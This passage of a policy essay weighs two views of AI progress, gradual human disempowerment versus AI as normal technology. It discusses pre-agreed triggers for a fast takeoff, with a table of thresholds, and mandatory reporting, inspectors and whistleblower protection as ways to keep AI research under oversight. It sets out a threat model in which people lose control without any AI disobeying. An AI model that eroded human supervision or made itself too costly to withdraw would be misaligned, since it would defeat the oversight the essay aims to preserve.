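Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve their interests.

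People could lose influence through steps that are each reasonable, without any AI disobeying an instruction. A company that relies on slower human managers loses business to one that uses AI, and a government that does the same falls behind its rivals. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, if taxes on AI companies replace most income tax, the government depends less on its citizens' work, a bit like a state funded by oil, and the companies gain influence over the laws that might have protected those citizens.

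On this view, it matters less whether self-improvement or ordinary investment produced the better AI. Businesses could replace workers with models that people had built at vast expense, and the loss of influence would be the same. A rise in the share of income going to capital would be a better warning than the speed of progress, as would a fall in the number of important decisions that people make themselves.

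Narayanan and Kapoor see slow change as grounds for confidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between better AI methods, useful products and widespread adoption. Even if research goes quickly, companies have to make AI reliable enough for each task, and people have to reorganise their work around it. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences.

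"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. It therefore favours making society resilient to accidents and misuse. It opposes drastic measures such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which could concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards. Rules written for an intelligence explosion could do lasting damage if the explosion never came.

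Both readings fit an economy in which growth is normal and AI improves every year, but they predict different roles for people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the people who supervise AI should remain able to overrule it, and organisations should be able to withdraw a system that works badly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, supervisors will increasingly approve what they don't understand, and withdrawing AI will become too expensive to consider. Governments could test this by asking hospitals, banks and ministries to run without certain AI systems for a day, much as they already practise for power cuts.

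Both readings could also be right at different times. People might supervise AI successfully for 20 years and then stop because supervision no longer seemed worthwhile. Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, but they may not adapt in people's favour.

### Triggers agreed in advance

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that policymakers prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or prepare ways for data centres to pause particular research workloads without shutting down everything else. Governments could also run war games and require companies to show adequate safeguards before expanding automated research.

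Any trigger needs both a threshold and a standard of proof for deciding whether it has been met. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up included a doubling, but its central estimate was slightly lower. The table shows when three versions of a "twice as fast" rule would take effect if later estimates had the same relative precision. It assumes that the pace starts at its old level and that estimates are available immediately.

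| Act when a doubling is | Central estimate needed | If the pace rises 20% a year | If the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 95% interval | 1.4 | 1.7 years | 3 months |
| The central estimate | 2.0 | 3.8 years | 6 months |
| Below the whole interval | 2.5 | 5.1 years | 8 months |

In the slow case, waiting for near-certainty takes more than three years, but the pace is still only 2.5 times its old level when the rule takes effect. In the fast case, it takes about five months, and the next doubling is then only four months away. In practice the fast case would be worse, because METR's estimate used a year of data. A rule for a fast takeoff therefore has to be triggered by weaker evidence, and it will sometimes cause a false alarm.

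False alarms are easier to accept if the first response is undemanding. After a plausible doubling, a company might only have to report monthly and admit outside evaluators. A stronger finding could lead to limits on new training runs. Anthropic already suggests in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures might be sensible.

A trigger based only on pace would also miss a takeoff that stayed just below the threshold. If AI progressed at 1.8 times its old pace for ten years, it would gain 18 years' worth of progress without setting off the trigger. A second trigger could depend on the total gain, as Altman and Brockman suggest. Addressing Kulveit and colleagues' concerns would require a third, based on how much people still do and decide.

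Governments could abuse any of these powers. A badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Publishing the trigger beforehand would let outsiders check whether officials had applied it equally, but only if they could also see some of the data.

### Mandatory reporting

Triggers are little use if companies can choose whether to report the figures. Existing laws in California and the EU do little to make companies disclose how far they have automated research, according to Toner and colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments consider requiring standard reports on the pace of progress, AI's share of research contributions, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI. These are most of the figures needed to tell self-improvement apart from ordinary investment.

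A legal duty to disclose information could have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said that AI companies were already quite willing to share information informally. If the law required certain figures, companies' lawyers might check everything and release only those figures. A fixed list could also include measures that become outdated, as the share of code written by AI soon will. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies might give detailed figures to the government and a more general report to the public, which would at least protect some trade secrets.

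A reporting requirement also has to define which companies it covers. In its June proposal for an American law, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds mostly measure investment, so they are easy to check, but the progress that the law is meant to detect could let capable models fall below them. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

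Reports from a company's own managers also need checking. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* mentions placing independent inspectors inside certain companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power stations. An inspector could notice within days that researchers had changed how they worked, while a quarterly report might not reveal this for months. But the inspector would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the change and enough independence to report it.

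Employees are another source of information. Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and speeding up AI research is legal, so someone who thought their company was hiding a dangerous acceleration might have no protection. California's law includes new protections for staff at leading AI companies, and Toner and colleagues suggest that more targeted rules of this kind would help.

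In a single urgent case, a legislature could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. That evidence would establish what Anthropic knew in October 2026, but tracking a slow takeoff would require the same figures every year. Neither a subpoena nor an American reporting law would reach foreign companies that refused to cooperate. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies might have to use their intelligence services to find out how far those companies have automated their research.
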